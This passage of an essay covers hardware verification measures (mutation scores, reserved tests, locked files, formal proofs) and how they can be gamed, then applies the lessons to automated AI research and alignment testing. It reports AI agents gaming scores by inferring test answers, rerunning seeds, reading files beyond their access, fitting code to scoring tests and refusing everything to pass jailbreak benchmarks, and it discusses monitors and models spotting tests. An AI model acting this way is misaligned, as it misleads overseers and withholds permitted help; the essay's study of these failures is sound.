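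To show that the scoreboards can report a failure, Vedantam also gave them 14 deliberately wrong expectations, such as a flipped bit or two words in the wrong order, and they flagged all 14. The result means that the scoreboards don't accept everything, but they could still check too few signals. A scoreboard that compared only the FIFO's output words would pass the same kind of trial and still miss a wrong "full" signal. Vedantam avoids calling this mutation testing because the design itself never changed.

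The coverage result also has limits. The 12 runs used several versions of the agent and were not compared with simply running more random tests. Other runs began with notes left over from an earlier session and stalled at their starting coverage. Vedantam did not record how many runs stalled, and now clears the notes before each run.

### Selecting for tests that pass

Vedantam's stopping rule at least requires a comparison of data. Many generators only have to produce tests that pass on code presumed correct. Goli and colleagues, for instance, define AgentDV's pass rate this way. Checking tests this way is reasonable for removing false alarms, but it can favor tests that check very little.

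Suppose each check a generator writes has an independent 95% chance of being right. A test with ten checks then passes on a correct design about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), while a test with no checks always passes. Training that rewarded only passing would push the generator toward writing tests with no checks.

If the code is faulty, the rule is worse, because it removes the tests that exposed the fault. *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (2024) describes a tool that discards any test that fails on its first run, because it can't distinguish a bug in the code from a wrong assertion in the test. The tool then keeps the remaining tests that add coverage.

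Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted faults in 145 past changes to three Python projects, choosing only faults that the projects' own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the faulty code and revised them until they passed and covered the changed lines, or until it ran out of attempts. Tests that still fail are usually discarded, but the researchers saved them to see what this rule keeps and what it throws away.

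| On the faulty code | On the corrected code | What the test does | Share of tests | Kept by the usual rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Reveals the fault | 2.4–4.8% | No |
| Passes | Passes | Misses the fault | 41–70% | Yes |
| Passes | Fails | Treats the fault as correct | 8–17% | Yes |
| Fails | Fails | Contains some other error | 16–37% | No |

The rule discards every test that reveals the fault and keeps every test that enforces it. Between 83% and 91% of the enforcing tests still accepted the fault at the end of the project history the researchers followed. The shares may differ for hardware or for a stronger model, but the last column follows from the rule.

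Similar problems appear when the reward comes from a formal tool. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training a language model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. The model reached an average reward of 53.9% on problems held back from training, but this overstated its progress because some specifications were so weak that a poor program could satisfy them, and others gave away part of the solution. After the researchers filtered out such problems, the average was 9.7%. The remaining problems were also harder, so the drop doesn't measure exploitation alone.

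*SpecRL* (2026) deals with models that write the specification themselves. An empty requirement that the tool can prove may score higher than a meaningful attempt that fails, so its training program gives trivial specifications zero reward. A fixed list of trivial forms is easy to apply, but it might not include something like `!(full && empty)`.

A more general answer is to reward tests for detecting mutants. In the example with ten checks, a test could score the share of mutants it detects if it passes on the correct design, and 0 if it fails. The test with no checks would then score 0. The test with ten checks would average 0.30 if it caught half of the mutants whenever it passed.

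Several systems already use mutants this way. *AssertCoder* (2025) scores each hardware assertion by the mutants it detects and uses the results to write better ones. *Coverage-Driven RTL Assertion Generation with Formal Exploration and Neuro-Symbolic Refinement* (2026) treats undetected mutants as a list of behaviors that still need an assertion. In software, *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) describes a training reward that gives a bonus for each assertion that detects faulty variants of a program. None of these methods would catch a reference model copied from faulty RTL, so they supplement the rule of taking required behavior from the specification rather than replace it.

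A training program can also compare a generated assertion with a correct one. *Reward-Weighted On-Policy Distillation with an Open Property-Equivalence Verifier for NL-to-SVA Generation* (2026) uses a formal tool to test whether each assertion implies the other. The FIFO assertion with `>=` implies the one with `>`, but not the reverse, so the tool would identify the version with `>` as weaker. This check catches the typing mistake directly, but it requires a correct assertion, which a team may have for its training examples but not for a new design.

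## Which measures reveal a misleading coverage score?

Mutation testing measures how well a team's tests catch bugs by running the tests on many copies of the design, each with one small planted fault. The mutation score is the share of these copies that make at least one test fail. Unlike coverage, this score falls when someone deletes a checker that was catching faults.

### Making and scoring mutants

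Some tools edit the RTL directly. *GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) describes one that flips comparisons, inverts signals, reverses shifts, deletes assignments and makes registers hold their old values. Mutation Cover with Yosys (MCY), an open-source tool from YosysHQ, converts the RTL into a netlist, a network of connected components, then alters individual signals in it.

Some of these changes are harmless, and a good test suite should pass on them. MCY therefore runs a formal comparison as well as the tests. It searches for an input that makes the outputs of the original and the mutant differ in a way that matters, as defined by the engineer. YosysHQ's *Introduction to Mutation Coverage with Yosys (MCY)* uses a bit-counting circuit with one unused operation code, so the comparison ignores the outputs for that code.

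There are four possible results for each mutant:

| Test suite | Formal comparison | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Finds a relevant difference | The tests detect the mutant |
| Passes | Finds a relevant difference | The tests miss the mutant |
| Passes | Finds none | The mutant is equivalent to the original and leaves the count |
| Fails | Finds none | The tests or the comparison contain an error |

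The score follows a formula that *Mutation Sampling Technique for the Generation of Structural Test Data* (2007) gives for hardware:

mutation score = mutants detected ÷ (mutants generated − equivalent mutants)

Without the subtraction, a low score is hard to interpret. *VeriBugBench* (2026) divides by every mutant it generates. It improved the testbenches of several open-source projects, including a memory testbench that had repeated the same write and read at address zero 100 times, but the mean score rose only from 36.0% to 39.5%. The other 60% could be real blind spots, harmless changes or a mixture. A team with such a score tends to settle for some target below 100% and then can't tell which surviving mutants deserve attention.

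### Six mutants of the FIFO

The correct four-word FIFO accepts a write to a full buffer if a read happens in the same cycle. A ten-cycle test writes four words, reads and writes together once, reads four more times and idles for one cycle. It covers every line that handles reads and writes and fills all five occupancy bins and all four operation bins, but only 10 of the 20 cells in their cross.

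Three testbenches run this test, and all assert that "full" and "empty" are never both on. The first has no other checks. The second adds a scoreboard that checks the output words against expected values, and the third has a scoreboard that also checks the two status signals. All three have the same coverage, including the share of assertions triggered.

| Mutant | Assertion only | Scoreboard for words | Scoreboard for words and status signals |
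|---|---|---|---|
| A full buffer rejects a write even if a read frees an entry | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| The lowest bit of every stored word flips | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| "Full" turns on at three words | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| "Empty" never turns on | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| A full buffer accepts every write | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| `occupancy == 4` becomes `occupancy >= 4` | Equivalent | Equivalent | Equivalent |
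| **Mutation score** | **0 of 5 (0%)** | **3 of 5 (60%)** | **4 of 5 (80%)** |

The last mutant is equivalent because the buffer never holds more than four words. If it were counted, the best testbench would score 67%, and no test could raise the score above 83%.

Engineers can also use the surviving mutants to decide what to fix. The mutant whose "empty" signal never turns on survives the second testbench because the testbench never checks that signal, so it needs a better checker. The mutant that accepts every write survives all three because the test never writes to a full buffer without reading. Catching it takes one more cycle of stimulus.

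Published testbenches have equally basic gaps. Bhadra ran mutants through the testbenches of RTLLM, a benchmark for grading RTL written by language models. Of the 46 designs Bhadra could test, 33 had a mutation score below 95%, and the median was 74%. The testbench for an 8-bit adder accepted a design with its sum inverted. Bhadra did not remove equivalent mutants, so the true scores may be somewhat higher, but the adder with the inverted sum is not an equivalent mutant.

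### The cost of running mutants

Mutation testing requires a lot of computing time because every mutant needs its own simulation. If a full test run takes an hour, 1,000 mutants take 1,000 hours, or about six weeks on one machine.

In a software study, *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2023) needed 4.09 years of processor time to evaluate one fuzzer on 141,278 mutations in seven programs. That is about 15 minutes per mutation, even though they saved time by grouping mutations that were unlikely to interact and testing each group together.

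MCY saves time mainly by skipping runs whose results can't change the score. Once one test fails, the tests have detected the mutant, so the others needn't run. If the formal comparison finds no relevant difference, none of them need to. YosysHQ's *Methodology* recommends running the shortest tests first. Suppose a one-minute test detects 800 of the 1,000 mutants, and only the other 200 need the hour-long run:

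- everything on every mutant: 1,000 × 61 minutes ≈ 1,017 hours
- short test first: 1,000 × 1 minute + 200 × 60 minutes ≈ 217 hours

The shortcut is safe only if the fourth result in the table never occurs, so YosysHQ advises running everything on a small set of mutants before skipping anything.

A team can also run its tests on a random sample of mutants. If the tests catch 90% of 1,000 mutants, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points, which is precise enough for most decisions. Even if they catch all 1,000, they could still miss about 0.3% of all possible mutants, which on a large design could be hundreds of faults.

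Running mutants in parallel saves time but can distort the result. Bhadra found that a heavily loaded machine may push a slow simulation past its time limit. A tool that treats timeouts as detections then credits the testbench with detecting a mutant that would have survived on a lightly loaded machine. Bhadra runs the final measurement one mutant at a time and counts repeated timeouts against the testbench.

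Selecting which mutants to simulate has a similar risk. *BugGen 2.0* (2026) uses the history of earlier mutations to make this selection, which suits its purpose of supplying bugs with visible failures for debugging and training. But a team measuring its own testbench also needs the mutants that cause no visible failure, because those expose weak checks.

### Are planted faults easier than real ones?

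In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2021), Bundt, Fasano and colleagues ran eight software fuzzers on programs with planted bugs for a total of 733,000 processor hours. The fuzzers found 3,421 of the planted bugs but none of the 50 or more real bugs already reported in the same programs.

The planted bugs were in places that were easy to reach. A tool called LAVA had inserted most of them along paths that normal inputs take through the program. In the three programs with known real bugs, 172 of the 204 planted bugs were at most one branch away from code that the fuzzers usually reached within an hour. Two real bugs in a program that identifies file types were at least two functions beyond such code. In the database SQLite, the fuzzers never reached 34% of the code blocks that run when known bugs occur.

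The result of zero out of 50 overstates the difference, though. Most of the real bugs show up only with a memory checker, which Bundt and colleagues left off because the planted bugs crash without one. Another 17 required command-line options that the fuzzers did not use. No fuzzer could have found those in this experiment.

Most of LAVA's bugs crash the program when part of the input matches a particular value, whereas a mutation tool can alter any line or signal, including logic that tests seldom reach. Many of the resulting mutants are hard to detect. The best fuzzer in the study by Görz and colleagues reached 30.9% of the mutations and detected only 8.8%. The study also linked 71 of 100 recent security vulnerabilities to its mutations, so small artificial faults can stand in for many real ones, but the other 29 are a reason not to rely on mutants alone.

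There is little evidence from hardware. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve language models read RTL and judged whether it was correct. On the same designs, they missed 28 of 504 real bugs, all from code written by language models, but only 9 of 504 mutants. Mutants were easier for the models to catch, probably because a swapped operator stands out in the code. Simulation doesn't depend on how noticeable a bug is to a reader, so the result may not carry over to test suites.

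The difficulty also depends on the choice of faults. Encarsia injects bugs that follow patterns from real processor bugs, which makes them more realistic but also limits them to the kinds of mistakes people have already made. A whole missing feature, or a misread rule that affects several blocks, is hard to imitate by changing one line. A low mutation score is therefore strong evidence that the tests are weak, but a high score is more limited evidence that they are good.

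### Raising the mutation score without improving the tests

A mutation score is a fraction, so a team can manipulate it much as they can manipulate coverage. In the FIFO example, a tool could add mutants that flip each of the other seven bits of the stored word. The scoreboard that compares only words would detect all seven with the comparison it already makes. Its score would rise from 60% to 83%, even though it still ignored the "empty" signal. *Search-Based Generation of Undetected Quantum Circuit Mutants* (2026) explains that the score is inflated, without added evidence, by duplicate mutants and by mutants that any test detecting some other mutant will also detect.

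Labelling inconvenient surviving mutants as equivalent works like a false waiver, and Bhadra documents a case. Before auditing RTLLM, Bhadra had built a suite of 60 design tasks and required each testbench to detect at least 95% of its mutants. All 60 seemed to pass, but Bhadra had set the mutation tool to exclude certain mutants from 12 of the tasks, having reasoned that they were equivalent.

Bhadra later ran the 72 excluded mutants. The existing testbenches detected 36 of them, so those were not equivalent. The other 36 survived, but nobody had shown that they were equivalent. Including all 72 reduced the number of passing testbenches from 60 to 49.

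It fell again, to 46, when Bhadra also stopped crediting the testbench with mutants that did not compile and mutants that only a formal property had caught. The scoring program also had a bug. If the hidden test files were missing, every mutant failed with the same setup error, and the program reported a perfect score. The program now scores mutants only after the original design passes.

Ten of the 60 testbenches had been revised specifically to reach 95%. Their median score before revision was 77.5%, and only three of the ten reach the threshold under the corrected rules. The revisions had combined real improvements with exclusions. This evidence comes from Bhadra's own audit, and there is no sign that Bhadra meant to deceive anyone. The case shows how easily a strict target can lead a careful person to adjust the count. A formal comparison like MCY's would have been a safer basis for each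 exclusion. Wu and colleagues used a commercial formal tool in this way when preparing the mutants for their assertion benchmark.

### Training a generator on mutants

In *GRPO with State Mutations*, Kochar, Pinckney and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write test plans for small RTL designs and included mutant detection in its reward.

The model receives a description of the design and RTL that may contain a bug. It writes a plan that states what might be wrong, which inputs would reveal it and what the correct output would be. A larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, turns the plan into a testbench, which a simulator runs on the correct design and on mutants. The reward has four parts:

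- 1 point if the correct design passes
- up to 1 point for the share of mutants detected, but only if the correct design passes
- 0.8 points if another language model approves of the plan
- 0.2 points for avoiding non-English characters

Without the condition on the mutant points, a testbench that always reported a failure would detect every mutant and get full credit. In the last two parts, a plan that is wrong but reads well can still earn 1 point.

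As in CHORUS, the model learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same reward, and on hard designs every answer may fail. Kochar and colleagues therefore put different mutants of the same design into each group, a method they call state mutation. The prompts stay similar enough to compare, but some bugs are easier to expose than others, so the rewards within a group vary more often.

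They tested the models on 500 designs with three mutants each. The last column below is the second figure divided by the first.

| Model | Correct design passes | Correct design passes and mutant fails | Share of passing tests that detect the mutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 15.7% | 6.7% | 43% |
| Small model, ordinary reinforcement learning | 27.2% | 10.5% | 39% |
| Small model, state mutation | 33.3% | 13.9% | 42% |
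| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 20.6% | 10.6% | 51% |

Training roughly doubled the share of useful tests, and the small model overtook a much larger one. Nearly all of the gain came from writing correct expected outputs more often. The last column hardly changed, which means a test that passed on the correct design was no more likely than before to expose the bug. (The trained model may have passed on harder designs, which would hide some improvement.) Writing correct expected outputs is valuable because it prevents false alarms, but it is a different skill from finding bugs, and the combined figure doesn't show which skill improved.

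The experiment also can't show whether the model overfitted to its mutants. Kochar and colleagues set aside designs for the evaluation but planted bugs from the same 14 categories as in training, such as swapped operators, off-by-one indexes and faulty resets. A model could score well by learning to look for only those kinds of mistake. None of the 14 is a missing condition like the one in the FIFO, and the evaluation included no bugs made by human designers. Training on ten categories and testing on the other four would check for overfitting directly, and testing on a collection of real bug fixes would be better still.

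Their filter for equivalent mutants can also mistake buggy designs for correct ones. They ran a million random tests on each mutant and treated it as equivalent if the outputs never differed. Random stimulus usually needs more than a million tests to fill a 1,024-entry FIFO. A mutant that misbehaved only when such a FIFO was full would therefore usually be grouped with the correct designs, so the training data probably lacks some of the rare bugs that engineers most need help with.

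### Separating feedback from scoring

An agent needs to see failures to fix them, but the more it sees of the final test, the less meaningful its score is. *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (Yu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in HORIZON, an agent that edits hardware code, runs the benchmark's own tests and repeats until they pass. With GPT-5.3, HORIZON completed every benchmark tested. Its pass rate on writing checkers rose from 3.8% after the first round to 100% after nineteen.

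During those rounds, the agent could read the simulator's messages and failure logs from the same tests that decided its final score. Yu and colleagues warn that it may have fitted its code to those tests instead of the specification. They did not measure how often this happened. They propose giving the agent detailed feedback from one set of tests while it works, then scoring it on a reserved set that it never sees. The reserved set could include random tests, an independent reference model or a formal comparison with a correct design.

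The same idea works for mutants. A team could give the generator the surviving mutants from one group and calculate the final score on another. If the generator's tests detect 95% of the first group and 70% of the second, much of the progress was specific to the first group. The groups should differ in the type and location of their faults. If both contain flipped bits in the same stored word, one comparison will detect them all, and a high score on the second group won't be evidence that the tests detect other faults.

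Reserved tests also become less reliable as a team uses them to choose among more versions of a generator. Suppose 50 versions would each detect 80% of all possible mutants, and the team scores each one on its own random sample of 100 reserved mutants. Chance alone gives those scores a standard deviation of 4 points, so the best of the 50 would score about 89% on average. A team that reported that score would overstate its generator's detection rate by about 9 points, even if nobody had seen the reserved mutants.

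### Locked files and hidden conditions

Reserved tests don't help if the agent can edit the program that runs them. CLOSER-Bench (Zhou et al.) locks the testbenches, reference models and tool scripts that the agent has no reason to change. Its final evaluation rebuilds everything from the agent's source files with clean copies of the scripts. It also changes conditions such as bus width, transfer length and how often the receiver stalls. New random seeds alone would be a weaker test, because code fitted to one bus width could pass with any seed.

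Read access needs the same care. In some tasks in Bhadra's suite, agents were supposed to see only the design files, but a missing check let them open other files in the workspace. In 56 runs, two models read a public testbench five times in total. They could not read the tests that determined the score, because the scoring program added those only after the agent had finished.

CLOSER-Bench's rule that failed mutant builds stay in the total can change a score considerably. Suppose a testbench detects 12 of 20 mutants, misses five, and fails to compile with the other three:

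- failed builds removed: 12 ÷ 17 = 71%
- failed builds counted: 12 ÷ 20 = 60%

Bhadra does remove mutants that don't compile, and the two rules can both be right. A mutant with a syntax error provides no information about the testbench. But if the mutant is valid and the agent's testbench causes the compile failure, removing the mutant rewards the agent for breaking the build. An evaluator can avoid confusing the two cases by checking that every mutant compiles before the agent starts, then keeping the total number of mutants fixed.

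In one CLOSER-Bench task, the agent writes a testbench for a circuit that connects a 64-bit bus to a 128-bit one. Its score is the share of 17 hidden faults that the testbench detects, or zero if the testbench raises a false alarm on the correct design. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 detected all 17 in under 11 minutes. An agent using Big-Pickle detected one, and another using DeepSeek-V4 scored zero because of a false alarm. All three had repaired bugs in the same circuit in both attempts, so skill at repairing a design did not guarantee skill at testing it. Each agent had only one attempt at the testbench, and Zhou and colleagues planted the faults by hand, so the results demonstrate the scoring rule more than they rank the models.

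### What formal proof adds

Every measure so far depends on which inputs the tests apply. *What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?* (2026) treats agreement in simulation as evidence about one sampled sequence of inputs, so it also attempts a formal proof. A complete proof covers every input that its assumptions allow. For the FIFO, a formal tool could prove that a full buffer stays full after a simultaneous read and write. On the faulty version, it would return a short sequence of inputs that breaks this rule.

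YosysHQ's tutorial first runs mutation testing on the bit counter with an ordinary testbench. It then adds a formal testbench that checks the output for every combination of inputs, which raises the mutation score to 100%. The formal testbench defines the count differently from the design, for example by requiring that setting one more bit in a word raises the count by one. YosysHQ chose this approach because a person who writes the same logic twice may make the same mistake both times.

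The bit counter has no memory, so the tool needs to examine only one step. Many formal checks on larger designs are bounded, meaning they explore a limited number of cycles from a starting state. A FIFO with 1,024 entries takes 1,024 cycles to fill, so a check limited to 100 cycles from reset would pass even if the FIFO lost data whenever it was full. Unbounded proofs avoid this limit, but on large designs the tool may never finish.

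A proof also establishes only the properties someone wrote, so a team needs to know which faults those properties would miss. *An Efficient Methodology for Mutation-Coverage-Collection of Formal-Property-Checking*, by Busch at the chipmaker Infineon, uses mutants to judge whether a set of properties is complete enough for sign-off. *How to Avoid the Pitfalls of Mixing Formal and Simulation Coverage* ranks mutation coverage above every other kind because it measures whether the checks detect errors.

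Assumptions are the easiest part of a proof to abuse. Engineers have to tell the tool which inputs are legal, or it will report failures that could never happen in the chip. But someone could add this line to the FIFO's proof:

`assume (!(read && write));`

The tool would then ignore every case with a simultaneous read and write, and would report that the faulty FIFO satisfies the rule even though it doesn't. An agent rewarded for completed proofs could learn to add such assumptions, much as one rewarded for coverage could learn to add waivers. Engineers therefore need to review the assumptions as carefully as the properties, and simulation can help by checking whether real traffic ever violates an assumption.

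### Comparing the measures

Besides the measures above, the table includes observability-based coverage and proof coverage.

| Measure | What it observes | Main cost | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observability-based coverage | Whether an error in the exercised code could reach an output | Extra analysis of each simulation | Bring values to outputs that no checker compares |
| Mutation score | Whether the tests and checks detect planted faults | Up to one full test run per mutant, plus the search for equivalent mutants | Label survivors as equivalent, add easy mutants, or train on the same kinds of fault |
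| Reserved tests or mutants | Whether results hold for cases the generator has not seen | Building a second set and keeping it secret | Score many versions and report the best |
| Locked files and a clean rebuild | Whether the result survives without the agent's changes to the scoring files | Mostly setup work | Exploit a file or build step that the lock does not cover |
| Varied hidden conditions | Whether the result depends on one configuration | More simulations and a design that supports several configurations | Fit the code to the likely range of conditions |
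| Proof coverage | Which logic the proofs relied on | Little beyond the proofs themselves | Write properties that involve a lot of logic but rule out few faults |
| Formal proof | Whether a property holds for every allowed input | Specialist work, and a tool that may not finish | Choose weak properties, or assume the failing cases away |

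## What does this case show about AI research that optimizes a proxy?

AI agents now do some machine-learning research in a loop much like coverage closure. An agent proposes a way to train a model, runs the training, receives a score and tries again. The parts correspond roughly as follows:

| | Hardware verification | Automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Coverage percentage | Result on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks |
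| Quality it stands for | A design without serious bugs | A method that works on new data and other models, or a model that behaves well in use |
| Agent that raises the score | Learned generator | Research agent |
| Independent test | Mutants, reserved tests, formal proof | Benchmarks the agent has never worked on, larger models, open-ended audits |

Coverage is an imperfect analogy for an AI benchmark because it does not depend on whether the design's outputs are right, whereas a benchmark checks each answer. A benchmark score is therefore closer to a pass rate on a fixed list of tests, and it misleads if the list is too narrow or the checks are too lenient. A research agent also changes the model that the benchmark measures, while a test generator does not change the design.

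### A weak model teaching a stronger one

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, imitated this problem in April 2026 by having a small language model teach a larger one. The teacher's labels contain errors, and the research agents had to find training methods that helped the student do better than its teacher. Their score was:

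performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels 80%, a student that reaches 75% scores 0.75.

The main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers is better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

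The gains only partly carried over to other settings. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to math and coding problems. The highest-scoring method worked on both, but the other failed on coding. They also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but its half-point gain was within the noise. They suspect they adapted it poorly, so this result is weak evidence against the method.

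The agents also gamed the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Some tried many random seeds and kept building on the luckiest result. Some worked out correct test answers from changes in the score. On the coding problems, agents ran the programs to see which worked, so they didn't need the teacher or the student.

Other agents found accidental patterns in the math and coding data that correlated with the right answers. Methods that used these patterns also did well on test problems that the researchers chose to differ from the training problems. A method can likewise do well on reserved mutants by using accidental patterns. Wen and colleagues recommend testing the agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

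### Training away ten alignment failures

A later experiment gave agents less opportunity to game the score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten alignment failures, which are ways an AI system can fail to do what people intend. The ten included deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a small open model.

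The agents had three to five benchmarks per failure. A method's score on each benchmark was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result, and the researchers combined these scores with a geometric mean. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 0% of three gaps would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero. An agent couldn't make up for no progress on a hard benchmark by doing well on easy ones, whereas a test generator can make up for missing hard bins by hitting easy ones if all bins have equal weight.

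For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The best methods also worked on larger models and did better in nearly all comparisons under Petri, an auditing tool in which a language model generates scenarios to provoke bad behavior.

Using several benchmarks seems to have been essential. When the researchers scored agents on just one benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), the winning method closed 70.9% of that gap. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed −11.9% (making the model worse) and 2.0%.

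Models could also score well on a single jailbreak benchmark by refusing everything. On two such benchmarks, methods that failed a separate check that models still answered harmless requests closed 80% and 95% of the gap, while methods that passed it closed 29% and 43%. One model answered only 6% of harmless requests. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law, since blanket refusal raises the score without improving the model's judgement of what is harmful.

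Even with several benchmarks, a higher score did not always mean better behavior. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the ranking. Petri's scale runs from 1 to 10, and lower scores are safer.

| Method's place in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| About a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
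| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement came by the middle of the ranking. With only four methods per failure, the researchers can't tell whether the improvement stops there or becomes too small to measure.

The experiment's check on general abilities could also miss harm, because it rejected a method only if an ability dropped by more than the margin of error. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but each drop was within that margin. Ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be due to chance, so the training probably did some harm that the check could not detect by looking at each method separately.

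A monitoring model, also Claude Opus 4.8, found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of the agents that cheated had rerun the same method to try for a higher score by chance, and the researchers reported none of the methods from these attempts as their result. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the model's misbehavior still tends to appear in its written reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

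Optimizing a score can also coincide with less gaming. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), one agent repeatedly rewrote another's code. The agent being rewritten saw only public scores, while the program used hidden scores to select new versions. Over eight days, the program accepted seven rewrites, and the improvements carried over to four benchmarks not used for selection.

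The researchers then had the agents speed up small pieces of GPU code, and counted a result as gaming if the speedup did not carry over to real training programs. The gaming rate fell from 55% (21 of 38 cases) for the first version to 32% (12 of 38) for the last. A human-designed agent's rate was 39%. Srikanth and colleagues don't know which rewrites caused the fall, and 38 cases are too few to measure it precisely. Still, their result is a good reason not to assume that optimizing a score always makes it steadily less trustworthy.

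### A coverage map for alignment

The hardware case can also support using coverage more widely. Yoav Hollander is chief technology officer of Foretellix, which makes verification tools for self-driving vehicles, and he helped create coverage-driven verification for chips. In 2026 he proposed using this method to train and test AI models for alignment.

His starting point was research in which Anthropic trained Claude on documents and stories that explain the principles behind good behavior. This worked much better than training on examples of good behavior alone. Hollander suggests choosing the stories and the tests from an explicit map of situations, which the team keeps revising as it learns more. The map has dimensions such as what tempts the model, what role it has and how severe the consequences are. A bucket, like a bin in a cross, combines values from some dimensions while the test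 generator randomizes the others. His example, with made-up numbers, has three buckets:

| Model's role | What tempts it | Coverage | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Profit | 23% | 0.5% |
| Assistant | Self-preservation | 100% | 1.1% |
| Researcher | Reputation | 95% | 5.2% |

Coverage here means the number of tests run on a bucket compared with the number planned. It should appear next to the failure rate because the chief executive's low rate comes from few tests. If the plan called for 1,000 tests per bucket, that rate would be about one failure in 230 tests, and the true rate could be above 2%, which might make the chief executive less safe than the assistant.

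The team would train the model on stories for each bucket, test it, and write more stories for the whole area around any failure. Further reinforcement learning on long tasks might undo this training, so the team would test every bucket again afterward, before deciding whether to release the model.

Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug?* (2026) gives an example that closely resembles the FIFO's dangerous cell. In a medical AI's training cases, a doctor is usually present when the illness is severe, so the AI learns to be careful when a doctor is present instead of when the illness is severe. It could pass tests on severe cases with a doctor and mild cases without one, but a severe case without a doctor would expose the mistake. A map that crosses severity with oversight includes this situation.

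Hollander claims that the method partly resists Goodhart effects. A steady supply of new random cases makes it harder for a model to pass the tests by behaving well in only a few convenient situations. Varied random tests succeeded in experiments by Gay and colleagues, which partly supports this claim. But Hollander adds that, as in hardware, the approach is "only as good as the checks".

He also proposes randomizing details of the test environment so that models can't easily distinguish a test from real use. This would reduce what models gain by behaving well only when tested. He expects an arms race, because more capable models will notice subtler clues. The accidental patterns that the agents found in the weak-to-strong experiment suggest another difficulty, since new cases from one generator may all contain the same clue.

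### Safety and security

Hollander concedes that coverage suits safety better than security. Safety engineers estimate how often accidents happen, but an attacker looks for the worst case. If a model misbehaves in one of 10,000 equally common situations, ordinary users will encounter the problem 0.01% of the time, but an attacker who knows the situation can trigger the misbehavior every time.

Hollander thinks training a mostly aligned model is more like safety, while defending against an already misaligned model is more like security. A misaligned model could be the attacker, by recognizing tests or hiding from the checks. The method's usefulness therefore depends partly on whether the team's model is mostly aligned or already misaligned, which the tests are supposed to help determine.

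In the comments on Foretellix's proposal, a reader named David argued that repeated testing is mostly unnecessary if a lab relies on giving its model good character, since experience doesn't make human chief executives more ethical. He made an exception for tests that check whether later training damages that character. Hollander replied that the tests are meant to find where the character training failed. He also argued that relying on good character leaves more of the specification unwritten, because it doesn't explicitly cover cases such as secretly fixing prices with a competitor.

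His reply is persuasive on the need for tests, but neither argument shows that a coverage map finds more failures than the tests labs already run. Hollander introduces Foretellix's version on the Effective Altruism Forum as "a methodology import argument, not a result." Another commenter, Yuxin Zhang, welcomed the idea and extended it to robot safety standards. In a later comment, Hollander asked how closely the idea resembles what labs do internally.

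### Does alignment research have what hardware has?

Hardware engineers have a written specification, even if it contains mistakes. For example, the FIFO's specification defines what should happen when a read and a write arrive together on a full buffer. AI labs also write down principles for their models, but people can disagree about how much a principle such as honesty allows a chief executive to withhold in a negotiation.

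Some requirements are also missing because nobody thought of them. Hollander describes a delivery robot that stood still and blocked a wheelchair user from leaving a street crossing. No one had specified that a robot could be unsafe while doing nothing. Chip specifications have omissions too, but a FIFO has a fixed set of inputs, while an AI chief executive could run almost any kind of business. Hollander calls this growth in the number of dimensions perhaps the hardest problem for his proposal. If a benchmark or map lacked a whole dimension, it would not show that anything was missing.

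Alignment researchers can run quick, repeatable simulations for some problems. Chen and colleagues could train a small model in half an hour and score it automatically, so their agents tried about 150 methods per failure. A realistic simulation of a company over several months would be much harder to build, so failures that appear only after months of work would be harder to notice. Unlike a FIFO, a language model can also sometimes recognize that it is in a simulation.

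A model may behave differently in use than it did in even a good simulation. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) points out that researchers can't safely put an advanced AI in a position to cause serious harm and watch what it does. A chip company can test its first chips in a laboratory, find a bug and pay for a respin, but an alignment team that waited for such feedback might discover its mistake only after the harm was done.

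Alignment researchers can inject faults to some extent. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) is a set of machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts that raise the public score but fail on hidden data. In one task, an agent could look up answers because the training and public test data described the same people or devices. Two judging models classified 57% of runs by seven agents as gaming the score. Telling agents to avoid such shortcuts lowered the rate only from 60% to 54%, and most of the agents that cheated had recognized the problem. The agents used models from early 2026, so these rates may not apply to newer models.

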